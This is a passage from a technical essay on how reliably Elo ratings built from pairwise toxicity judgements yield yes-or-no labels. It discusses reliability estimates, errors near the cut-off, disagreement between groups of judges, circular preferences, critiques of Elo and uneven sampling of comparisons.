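with the angle in radians. The same reasoning gives the share of labels that would change if the researcher repeated the exercise with a new panel of the same size. The correlation between the two panels' ratings equals the reliability, so that share is arccos(reliability)/π.

| Reliability | Wrong labels | Labels that differ between two panels |
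|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 10% |

Even at a reliability of 0.9, about 102 of 1,000 comments get the wrong yes-or-no label. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 sound high because people usually use them to describe rankings or scores. The same formula, with a reliability of 0.935, gives the earlier estimate of 82 wrong labels from running updates at K = 32.

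The errors gather near zero, where a small error is enough to change a label and where a bell-shaped pool is most crowded. At a reliability of 0.8, the chance that a label is wrong depends on the item's estimated rating as follows:

| Distance of the rating from zero, in standard deviations of the ratings | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | less than 0.01% |

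In a pool of 1,000 comments, about 383 would have ratings within half a standard deviation of zero, and these would account for about 122 of the 148 wrong labels. The 317 comments more than one standard deviation from zero, such as death threats and thank-you notes, would account for only about two. Many of the labels in between would be little better than guesses.

The formula would overestimate the number of wrong labels in a pool with two well-separated kinds of item, and underestimate it in a pool with even more items near zero. It also counts only random error, not labels that are wrong because the judges share a bias or because people start calling comments "toxic" at a rating above or below the pool's average.

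### Estimating reliability

Nobody knows the true ratings, so researchers have to estimate reliability from the comparisons. The most common measure is *scale separation reliability*:

(SD² − MSE) / SD²

The reliability of the ratings is (SD² − MSE)/SD², where SD is the standard deviation of the estimated ratings and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 224 points and each has a standard error of 100, the reliability is (50,176 − 10,000)/50,176, or 0.80.

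*Split-half reliability* is more direct. The researcher divides the judges at random into two groups, fits a separate set of ratings to each group's comparisons and correlates the two sets. After repeating this, often 100 times, the researcher reports the median or mean correlation. *Scale Separation Reliability* (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that the judges have to be split rather than the items, because splitting the items would discard the comparisons between the two halves. That could distort some ratings or make them impossible to estimate.

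Split-half reliability underestimates the reliability of the full panel, because each half of the judges supplies only about half the data. A standard correction turns a correlation of *c* into 2*c*/(1 + *c*), which raises 0.79 to 0.88, for example. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, found that the correction brings the two measures closer together, although the theory behind it was meant for tests made up of separate questions.

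Kinnear and colleagues recalculated scale separation reliability and split-half reliability for 101 sets of comparisons, and the medians were 0.91 and 0.79. In one set, from nine novice judges, the values were 0.76 and 0.26. By the formulas above, a reliability of 0.76 suggests that 16% of labels at a zero cut-off would be wrong. But with a split-half correlation of 0.26, labels from the two halves of the panel would differ for about 42% of items, compared with 50% for labels assigned by coin toss.

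### How many comparisons are enough

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) drew on 49 assessments and found that 10 to 14 comparisons per item gave a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 gave 0.90. The upper ends of these ranges are safer for planning. Kinnear and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and found that 20 comparisons per item usually achieve it.

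Their advice is easy to misread. They recommend collecting "ten comparisons for every representation", meaning ten times as many comparisons as items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about 20. For 1,000 comments, the targets work out as follows:

| Comparisons per comment | Total comparisons | Reliability | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7,000 | 0.70 | about 185 |
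| 20 | 10,000 | 0.80 | about 148 |
| 37 | 18,500 | 0.90 | about 102 |

If random error keeps shrinking as sampling theory predicts, reducing the number of wrong labels further, to 50, would take about 160 comparisons per comment, or 80,000 in total.

These figures are averages from other projects, mostly in education. In the data of Kinnear and colleagues, the number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in scale separation reliability. In three taste tests, of cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item. People like different foods, so this is probably real disagreement that more comparisons can't remove. In *Howzat?* (2024), judges compared hints for novice programmers, and the reliabilities for four sets of hints were 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60. At a reliability of 0.60, about 22% of labels at a zero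 cut-off would be wrong, compared with 16% at 0.76.

Researchers therefore need to calculate reliability from their own data. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) makes the same case for psychological tests and questionnaires. Across 889 datasets, the median separation reliability was 0.80, and a tenth of the datasets fell below 0.50. A very low value can also indicate a mistake in the data. Five of the ten items in the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale are worded in reverse, and the scale's reliability was negative before the researchers reversed those answers and 0.89 afterwards. Judges who pick the less toxic comment by mistake would cause the same kind of problem.

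The estimate of reliability is uncertain. In simulations with known true ratings, Crompvoets and colleagues found that scale separation reliability was close to the true value in most cases after 30 comparisons per item, but they recommend at least 41 to limit the risk of overstating it. Verhavert and colleagues compared the measure with correlations between real panels and concluded that it predicts well how far two panels would agree, but the evidence was mixed on whether it also measures how closely ratings match the truth. The mislabelling formula relies on it as a measure of closeness to the truth, so the formula's results are rough estimates.

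### What high reliability can hide

Neither measure can detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge counts swear words and ignores threats, the two halves of the panel will agree almost perfectly, and the ratings could have a reliability of 0.95 even though they measure swearing instead of toxicity.

Both measures can also miss a split between groups of judges. Suppose 60% of a large panel judges toxicity by rude words and 40% by hostility towards groups. A random division puts about the same mixture in each half, so the two halves produce similar ratings. The standard errors in scale separation reliability usually treat each answer as an independent draw from one shared set of ratings, but answers from the same judge all reflect that judge's idea of toxicity. Crompvoets and colleagues warn that this measure may overstate reliability when judges apply different "truths". Adaptive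 pairing can also inflate it.

Researchers can also check individual judges with a statistic called *infit*, which measures how far a judge's answers depart from what the fitted ratings predict. *Howzat?* plots infit against each judge's typical speed to see whether the less consistent judges were also faster. A judge who disagrees with everybody and takes one second per answer is probably not reading. But a slow, careful judge with a poor infit may have a minority view of the construct. Removing either judge raises the reliability, but removing the careful one does so by discarding a real disagreement.

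### Two groups, one rating

Suppose comment X is full of swear words, and comment Y politely argues that immigrants should be driven out of the country. In the 60% of judges who go by rude words, each picks X as more toxic nine times in ten. In the other 40%, each picks X only twice in ten. X's overall win rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

This puts X 85 Elo points ahead of Y. The first group's judgements alone would put X 382 points ahead, and the second group's would put it 241 points behind. The 85-point gap matches neither group's judgements, nor the average of the two gaps weighted by group size, which is 133. If X and Y were the whole pool, the zero cut-off would label X "toxic" and Y "not toxic", although two-fifths of the judges would usually say the opposite.

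The ratings would be the same if every judge found the two comments fairly close and picked X 62% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs to know which judge gave which answer.

The result also depends on which judges the researcher recruits. X stays ahead only if at least 43% of them go by rude words. If only 40% did, X's win rate would be 48% and Y would be labelled "toxic". With ten judges drawn at random from the original population, about one panel in six would contain four or fewer judges from the larger group and would put Y ahead. Asking those ten judges for more comparisons would not help. With 100 judges, the chance that Y comes out ahead is only about 1 in 5,000, so for this kind of disagreement it is better to recruit more judges than to ask each one for more answers. Even a perfectly representative panel, though, gives a rating that matches neither group's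 view.

### How far groups differ in practice

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* describes a dataset called PLURIHARMS, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI assistant were. Ratings for one request, about covertly favouring job applicants from prestigious universities, ranged from 0 (no harm) to 100 (extreme harm), with an average of 51.16. Despite this disagreement, a cut-off at 50 would label the request harmful, by a margin of about one point.

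In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared groups on a larger scale. They work at Prolific, which recruits research participants, and had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to pairs of AI models and say which was better. Out of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

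These shifts in rank may overstate the differences between groups, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a small change in rating could move a model several places. Prolific wrote in a post about an earlier release of the same project, *HUMAINE*, that the differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. That is reassuring for a ranking, but the effect on yes-or-no labels depends on how many items lie close enough to the cut-off for a small change in rating to move them across it.

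What people were asked made a large difference too. They called the two models level in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely give people a chance to judge safety. Either way, researchers get much less information from each answer about safety.

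*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped votes from LMArena by the language of the user's prompt and measured how often two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, preferred opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, this happened 42–47% of the time, mostly because votes on English prompts favoured one model and votes on prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian favoured the other. Some of the difference probably comes from the models rather than the judges, since a model may write better English than Polish. But when judges compare the same two comments, they all see the same text, so any difference between groups comes from the judges.

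### Testing a classifier against imperfect labels

Errors in the labels also distort the scores of any classifier that developers test against them. If a classifier's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The first term covers items where the classifier and the label are both right, and the second covers items where both are wrong and therefore agree. When 15% of labels are wrong, as happens at a reliability of 0.8, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% scores 81.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 71%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. A perfect classifier would score only 85%, so a developer might spend months trying to fix the classifier when the mistakes are in the labels.

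*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that both random errors and bias in the reference labels also distort the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If half the items are positive, the formula for accuracy also works for the AUC, so 15% random error lowers an AUC of 0.95 to 0.815.

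In this calculation, the better classifier still scores higher because label errors are equally likely on every item. Errors from a cut-off at zero are concentrated among borderline items, which can make the worse classifier score higher. Suppose the reliability is 0.8 and one classifier is 90% accurate, with all its mistakes on items more than half a standard deviation from zero, where the labels are nearly always right. Another is 88% accurate, with all its mistakes closer to zero, where almost a third of the labels are wrong. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the label errors, the first scores about 76% and the second about 81%. The second scores higher because many of its mistakes happen to match a wrong label.

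A bias that the classifier shares with the judges has an even larger effect. Suppose that, in a pool of 1,000 comments, 100 harmless ones are labelled wrongly because the judges dislike swearing, and the other 900 labels are right. A classifier without this bias makes 50 mistakes, spread evenly over the pool. Another classifier, which has learned the bias, makes 80 of the judges' 100 mistakes and 40 others.

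| | True accuracy | Disagreements with the labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the bias | 95% | 140 | 86% |
| Model with the judges' bias | 88% | 60 | 94% |

A developer who trusted these scores would choose the worse model. Models learn such biases easily if their training labels come from the same kind of judges as the test labels. More comparisons from those judges would not correct the scores, because the judges would mislabel the same 100 comments.

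## Judgements that do not fit on one scale

Elo ratings place every comment on a single scale. People's judgements may not fit on one scale, and then no set of ratings can reproduce them, however careful the judges are and however many comparisons the researcher collects. The zero cut-off still gives every comment a label.

### Circles in one judge and in a crowd

A person's judgements are circular if they find A more toxic than B, B more toxic than C, and C more toxic than A. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a sensible rule that leads to such a circle. An employer prefers the applicant with the higher IQ, but because IQ tests are imprecise, chooses by experience when the scores differ by 3 points or less. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to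 the third, because each has more experience and the IQs are close. But the employer prefers the third to the first, because their IQs differ by 4 points. Someone judging comments could be circular in the same way if they chose the more threatening comment when the difference in threat was clear, and the one with more rude words otherwise.

Majority judgements can form a cycle even when each judge ranks the items consistently. Suppose Ana ranks three comments A, B, C from most to least toxic, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. This is the *Condorcet paradox*, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785.

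The same thing can happen within one person over time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who offers an adviser a choice between two meeting places. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. As a result, she picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. Her choices look irrational to someone who doesn't know her teaching schedule.

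If every judge ranks A, B and C consistently, the group's preferences can still form a circle, but the three win rates in it can't average more than 67%. Each judge can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the win rates can't add up to more than 200%. If each win rate were 70%, at least one judge in ten would have to agree with all three statements.

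### Transitive is weaker than additive

Judges rarely agree completely, so researchers define transitivity in terms of win rates. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The conditions differ in what they require of A and C:

| Condition | Requirement | How often A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A beats C more often than not | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A does at least as well as B against every other item | At least 75% |
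| Additivity | The log-odds add up | Exactly 90% |

Elo assumes additivity, which means that log-odds add and odds therefore multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so A should beat C at odds of 9 to 1. Additive judgements always meet the strong condition, and judgements that meet the strong condition always meet the weak one, but the reverse is not true in either case.

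Careless judges are enough to break Elo's assumption that log-odds add up. If attentive judges would pick A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, Elo implies that they would pick A over C 99.7% of the time. If a tenth of all answers are coin tosses, the three rates become 90.5%, 90.5% and 94.8%, but the first two rates would imply 98.9% for the third under Elo.

Ratings can be more misleading when the comments are of different kinds. Suppose A and B make the same personal insult, but A adds a swear word. C and D make the same vague threat, but C adds the victim's name. The worse version of each is easy to pick, so A beats B and C beats D 95% of the time. Comparing an insult with a threat is harder, and 55% of judges pick the insult as worse, whichever versions they see. The majority choice in every pair is then consistent with the order A, B, C, D.

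If judges compare all six pairs equally often, the batch fit gives A +104, C +65, B −65 and D −104. The zero cut-off labels C "toxic" and B "not toxic", although most judges find B more toxic than C. B's rating is low because the pool contains a slightly worse version of the same insult, and C's is high because the pool contains a milder version of the same threat. Judges who are each perfectly consistent but have different rankings could give these answers, and more comparisons would only confirm the ratings.

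These judgements meet the weak condition but not the strong one. B ranks above C, yet C beats D 95% of the time and B beats D only 55% of the time.

### What the zero cut-off does with a circle

In the simplest circle, comment A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and judges compare the three pairs equally often. Each comment wins 70% of its comparisons against one opponent and 30% against the other, so it wins half of them overall. Three ratings of zero match those wins, so the batch fit rates all three comments at zero. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning for both comments in every pair, when the actual chances are 70% and 30%.

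No comment is above zero, so the rule as written labels all three "not toxic". A real sample would almost never split exactly 70 to 30 on every pair, so chance would push one or two comments over the line. (If judges compared some pairs more often than others, the ratings would differ from zero even with unlimited answers.)

In the running update, the order of the answers decides. Suppose judges compare each pair once, the results follow the circle, and K is 32:

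| Order of results | A | B | C | Labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | −1.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 | B and C |
| B beats C, C beats A, A beats B | +0.8 | −1.5 | +0.7 | A and C |
| C beats A, A beats B, B beats C | +0.7 | +0.8 | −1.5 | A and B |

In each of the other three possible orders, only one comment ends above zero, a different one each time. With thousands of comparisons, the ratings would keep fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 43 points, so each label would be nearly random. Averaging over many orders would bring the ratings back towards zero, which accurately summarises the wins but doesn't help in choosing a label.

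### Splitting judgements into a ranking and a circle

Most pools fall somewhere between a perfect scale and a pure circle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to separate the two parts when every pair has a known win rate:

1. Convert each win rate into log-odds, here in Elo points.
2. Give each item a rating equal to its average log-odds against all the items in the pool, counting zero for itself.
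3. For each pair, subtract the gap between the two ratings from the log-odds. What remains is the circular part.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time instead of the 90% that Elo implies. The ratings are +144, 0 and −144, and the split is:

| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds in Elo points | Gap between ratings | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
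| A against B | 75% | +191 | +144 | +47 |
| B against C | 75% | +191 | +144 | +47 |
| C against A | 20% | −241 | −288 | +47 |

The last column is the same for every pair because it describes a flow from A to B to C and back to A. This flow exists even though the judgements are transitive. Ratings can reproduce all the win rates only if the log-odds around every group of three items add up to zero, and here they add up to 141.

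To measure how much the ratings leave out, the researcher can divide the sum of the squared numbers in the last column by the sum of the squared log-odds. The result is a share because the squares of the two parts always add up to the total. It is 5% in this example and 100% in the circle with three win rates of 70%. For the two insults and two threats it is about 50%, even though the majorities form a perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking is weak evidence that one scale fits.

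The batch fit matches total wins instead of average log-odds, so its ratings differ somewhat from these averages unless the judgements are additive. Neither set of ratings can represent the circular part.

In real data, judges have often compared only some of the pairs. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) extends the method to incomplete and unbalanced comparisons by finding the ratings that come closest to the observed differences. The remainder then consists of circles among three items and a *harmonic* component, which is made up of longer circles that can't be broken down into threes. This happens if judges compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. The researcher can see that the four results clash, but can't trace the clash to any group of three.

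### Telling real circles from chance ones

A few circular answers are weak evidence that judgements don't fit on one scale, because chance can produce them. If three comments are equally toxic and judges choose at random within each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. Taking a majority vote doesn't help in this case, because with any odd number of votes per pair, whether five or 5,001, the majorities still form a circle a quarter of the time.

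Circles also appear when the judgements fit Elo perfectly. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%, one judgement on each pair gives a circle 11% of the time. But when judgements fit Elo, both directions are equally likely. Here, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 5.6% of cases, the same share as the reverse. In the circle with win rates of 70%, one direction occurs 34% of the time and the other 3%. A strong tendency in one direction is therefore better evidence that the judgements do not fit on one scale than the number of circles is.

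Regenwetter and colleagues give another reason to distrust counts of circles. They take 102 items in a perfect order and reverse the judgement on just one pair. This creates one circle if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the first and last items.

Testing whether three comments form a circle requires repeated answers on the same pairs. By a rough calculation, if the win rates in the circle are 70%, a researcher who already suspects those three comments needs about 17 answers per pair for an 80% chance of detecting that the log-odds don't add up. The milder departure in the table above, with win rates of 75%, 75% and 80%, would take about 200 per pair. The Twitter experiment by Narimanzadeh and colleagues had two answers per pair. A researcher who searches thousands of groups of three for the worst case needs a stricter test, because some groups will look circular by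 chance.

### How often human judgements are circular

Tversky designed his experiments to produce circles, not to measure how common they are. In the first experiment, students chose between five gambles, from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. They saw the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as parts of a disc, so the chances of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. He expected them to choose by payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles and by chance of winning when comparing distant ones.

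Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers suggested this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student preferred each gamble to the next one down the list 75–85% of the time, yet preferred the last to the first 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly. Another student described using almost exactly the rule that Tversky had in mind but, when asked, did not think it would lead to circular choices, though the student was not sure.

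Regenwetter and colleagues dispute what this shows. They point out that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct statistical distribution and found only one significant violation. They also argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test of whether a person is consistent, as the adviser with three classrooms illustrates. Their own test asks whether a changing mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the answers. For any three options it requires that

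P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

This is another form of the 200% limit from the Condorcet example. Six of Tversky's eight students were outside the limits, but only one significantly. Of 107 sets of answers pooled across participants, 12 were outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. Only one student was significantly outside the limits, in two of the three sets. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives, so it had a reasonable chance of finding violations.

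Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts two ways of analysing such data and points out that the one Regenwetter and colleagues use assumes a person draws at random from a mixture of preferences at each choice. *Risky decision making* reports that recent studies failed to replicate Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways.

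Much of this dispute matters little for yes-or-no labels. Regenwetter and colleagues make a strong case against the charge that people are inconsistent, but a crowd can pass their test even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Elo ratings fail on that crowd. The ratings depend only on how often each item wins, so a cycle produced by reasonable people with different priorities does as much harm as one produced by confused people. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) raise the same issue in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, noting that Tversky's analysis did not allow each participant a different true order.

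Choices between gambles designed to produce circular preferences are also a poor guide to judgements of ordinary comments. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, provide closer evidence. They collected short arguments from debate websites on 32 topics, such as whether schools should require physical education, and formed every pair within each topic. Five crowdworkers judged each of the 16,927 pairs. They could call two arguments equally convincing, and had to give a reason. Some praised statistics, others praised logic or a moral point, and others objected to a harsh tone. Since workers judged the arguments on such different grounds, circular majorities would not be surprising.

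The researchers estimated the most likely verdict on each pair and removed the least reliable 5%. They then added the verdicts to a graph one at a time, leaving out any that would create a cycle. With ties excluded, they left out an average of 35 verdicts per topic, or about 9% of those remaining. With ties allowed, they left out 132, or about 26%. Small differences may explain part of this, since a judge can rate A equal to B and B equal to C but still notice that A is better than C.

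Habernal and Gurevych conclude that convincingness behaves like a strict order if ties are not allowed. This conclusion is somewhat generous, because leaving out every verdict that makes a circle guarantees an order. The 9% is more informative, though it mixes real circles with errors. Fewer verdicts clashed when the researchers added the most reliable ones first, which suggests that errors caused many of the circles.

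Other researchers treat circles mainly as a sign of carelessness. *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness* found that filtering crowdworkers' answers for transitivity removed noise more effectively than another filter. This may well improve the training data, but it also deletes real circles. A researcher who filters this way can't cite the consistency of the remaining judgements as evidence that they fit on one scale.

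In the largest recent test, Tang and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million votes between 129 chatbots in Chatbot Arena. They estimated a circular pattern from half of the votes and found that it helped to explain the other half, so the votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. But the circular part was too small to be of practical use. A rating system that can represent circular patterns predicted the votes no better than Elo, with an average log loss of 0.661 for both. This is encouraging for chatbot rankings but may not apply to comments, because a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses average out over thousands of prompts, while a comment is the same text in every comparison.

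### Elo's critics and the case for keeping it

Balduzzi and colleagues object that Elo has no predictive power in a circular game. Rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings, so Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins. They found a less artificial example among eight Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo gave the first version a 41% chance against the second and a 58% chance against Zen, so its predicted favourite was wrong in both matchups.

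Their alternative gives each player two more numbers to describe the circular part, and it predicted the correct favourite in all three pairings. However, a close fit is not surprising, because three numbers for each of eight programs give the system up to 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that Elo can fail even when no preferences form a circle. In one example from a family they describe, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, so A should come first. But with equal sampling, B wins 65% of its comparisons overall and A only 60%, so the batch fit puts B at +76 and A at +51.

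Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two scores. When the game is transitive, one score is the player's strength and the other is its consistency, meaning how reliably it beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. To test this, they hid 20% of the pairings in a range of games and predicted them from the rest. Two scores predicted better than Elo on average, especially in games with strong cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On purely random results, two scores predicted worse than Elo because the extra numbers fitted noise.

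Tang and colleagues accept the criticism of the model but not the conclusion that people should abandon Elo. They tested eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Scrabble and the chatbot votes, and rejected the Bradley–Terry model for all of them. They then compared how well different systems predicted the next result. The more flexible system in this table gives each player several numbers and can represent circles. Lower log loss is better, and coin tossing scores 0.693:

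| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | More flexible system |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 |

In both Go and chess, plain Elo did slightly worse than the flexible system, and TrueSkill, a system related to Elo, did best. Tang and colleagues describe "Elo-like" systems as ahead in these games too, which is true only if the term includes related systems such as TrueSkill.

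They explain that a system's total loss has two sources. One is the error that would remain with the best possible settings, which is larger for a simple model that doesn't fit. The other is the added error from learning those settings from limited data, which is larger for a complex model. In simulations with 100,000 comparisons, Elo did well with 1,000 players because each had only about 200 comparisons. With 100 players and about 2,000 comparisons each, the flexible systems could do better than Elo. In the real datasets, too, the error from learning was usually the larger source below about 2,000 comparisons per player.

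Labelling projects are far below that level. In the plan for 1,000 Twitter conversations, each conversation would appear in about 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, Tang and colleagues have the stronger argument about prediction, and a researcher who switched to a more complex system would probably get worse forecasts. The critics are still right about what the ratings leave out, because a shortage of data makes the circular part of the judgements hard to estimate but doesn't make it smaller.

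### From good predictions to correct labels

Tang and colleagues also found in simulations that systems that predicted results well usually picked the right favourite in each pair. They prove that if both items in each comparison are drawn at random from the whole pool, the batch fit ranks items by their overall win rates as the data grow. That order is correct under strong stochastic transitivity but may be wrong under weak stochastic transitivity, and they warn against trusting Elo blindly.

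The example of the insults and threats shows that a label can be wrong even when the ratings predict comparisons fairly well. With A at +104, C at +65, B at −65 and D at −104, the ratings favour the right comment in five of the six pairs, and their average log loss is about 0.62, clearly better than coin tossing. They wrongly favour C over B, and the zero cut-off falls between those two comments. An average over all comparisons gives a mistake on this pair no more weight than a mistake on two comments that would get the same label.

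A researcher can test for this problem by holding back some comparisons between items just above the cut-off and items just below it. If the items labelled "toxic" don't win most of them, the ranking is wrong near the cut-off, where it determines the labels. The researcher would need to combine results from many pairs, because detecting a 55% majority on a single pair takes nearly 800 answers. Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the cut-off is in the right place, since comparisons measure only how far apart items are.

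## Uneven sampling of comparisons

In a large pool, judges see only a small part of the possible pairs, and which pairs they see depends on chance, convenience or a computer program. Some comments appear more often than others, some are compared with stronger ones, and some pairs come up repeatedly. Any of this can change a comment's label at the zero cut-off, even if every judge answers carefully.

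### Comments that judges rarely see

In the simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, three votes on each of the 512 items take as many judgements as 1,536 comparisons, in which the average item appears six times. But if a program draws the pairs at random, about 32 items (6%) appear at most twice, about ten appear 12 times or more, and probably one never appears.

A comment's rating changes only when a judge compares it with something. At K = 32, a comment that wins two comparisons against average opponents reaches only +31, even if it is a death threat. One win and one loss leave it within a point of zero. For a comment with a true rating of +200, the rough chances of a wrong label are:

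| Comparisons | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 28% |
| 5 or 6 | 14% |
| 11 or 12 | 6% |

These figures assume that opponents' true ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that the label follows the majority of results, with ties decided by a coin toss. A second comparison doesn't reduce the risk, because it either agrees with the first or creates a tie.

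A comment that no judge has seen keeps its starting rating of zero, so the rule labels it "not toxic". A batch fit with a penalty on extreme strengths gives the same result. Someone who has only the labels can't distinguish this comment from a thank-you note that lost 40 comparisons.

Researchers can avoid the problem without collecting more comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn's random schedule pairs every item once per round. Six rounds of 256 pairs use the same 1,536 comparisons, and every item appears exactly six times.

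### Strong and weak opponents

Even a comment with enough comparisons may be compared with an unusual set of opponents. Suppose comment X has a true rating of +100 but is compared only with comments whose true rating is +300. It should win 24% of the time, so a researcher who only counted wins would think it mild. Elo and the batch fit both adjust for the strength of opponents, but not equally well.

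The running update uses the opponents' ratings at the time of the comparison. If they have already reached +300, X's expected score at the start is only 15%. X therefore gains points on average although it loses about three comparisons in four, and after six comparisons its rating is about +16. If the opponents are new and still rated zero, X's expected score is 50%, and six comparisons lower its rating to about −45. The update doesn't restore the lost points when the opponents' ratings rise later, so only further comparisons can correct X's rating.

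The batch fit uses the opponents' final ratings for every comparison, early or late. With enough answers, it puts X at +100. It needs more answers if the opponents are far away, because the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning. The product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.083 for two comments 400 points apart, so one even match gives about as much information as three comparisons with that gap.

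The correction also relies on Elo's assumption that log-odds add up, which fails if some judges are careless. Suppose a tenth of all answers are coin tosses, and a comment with a true rating of +30 is compared only with comments that other evidence places firmly at −370. Attentive judges would pick it 91% of the time, but with the coin tosses it wins 87%, which corresponds to a lead of 327 points instead of 400. The batch fit therefore puts the comment at −43, and it loses its "toxic" label. The coin tosses would have made no difference if the comment had been compared with others at its own level.

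### Batches that never meet

Suppose one team of judges compares 100 comments from an extremist forum, another compares 100 from a knitting forum, and nobody compares comments across the two forums. Each batch's ratings then average zero, as they would in two separate pools, and both forums get a similar share of "toxic" labels. The researcher may not notice, because all 200 ratings are in one file and appear to be on the same scale.

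A batch fit without a penalty fails here because the comparisons don't meet Ford's condition. Adding a penalty on squared strengths hides this failure by letting the program find a solution. However, that solution centres each batch on zero separately, and the apparent gap between the forums comes entirely from the penalty.

Comparisons across the two batches solve the problem, provided the researcher uses the right method. If the forums are really 200 points apart, fitting all the comparisons at once can estimate the gap with a standard error of about 41 points from 100 comparisons between comments about that far apart, assuming that the ratings within each batch are accurate. With the running update at K = 32, each of those 100 comparisons moves only about 8 points between the batches on average, for a total of roughly 800 points, or 8 for each comment in the harsher batch. The two averages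 end up about 16 points apart instead of 200.

A ranking can also be wrong when too few of the possible pairs are compared. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, simulated 2,000 comparisons among seven AI models with known strengths. When any model could be compared with any other, the batch fit ranked all seven correctly. When each model could be compared with only some of the others, the fit put the four weakest in the wrong order.

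### Pairs that judges compare more often

If judgements fit Elo's assumptions, comparing one pair more often than the rest makes the estimated gap between those two items more precise. Given enough judgements, the ratings end up the same as they would have with even sampling. If the judgements don't fit those assumptions, the ratings also depend on which pairs the researcher chose to compare more often.

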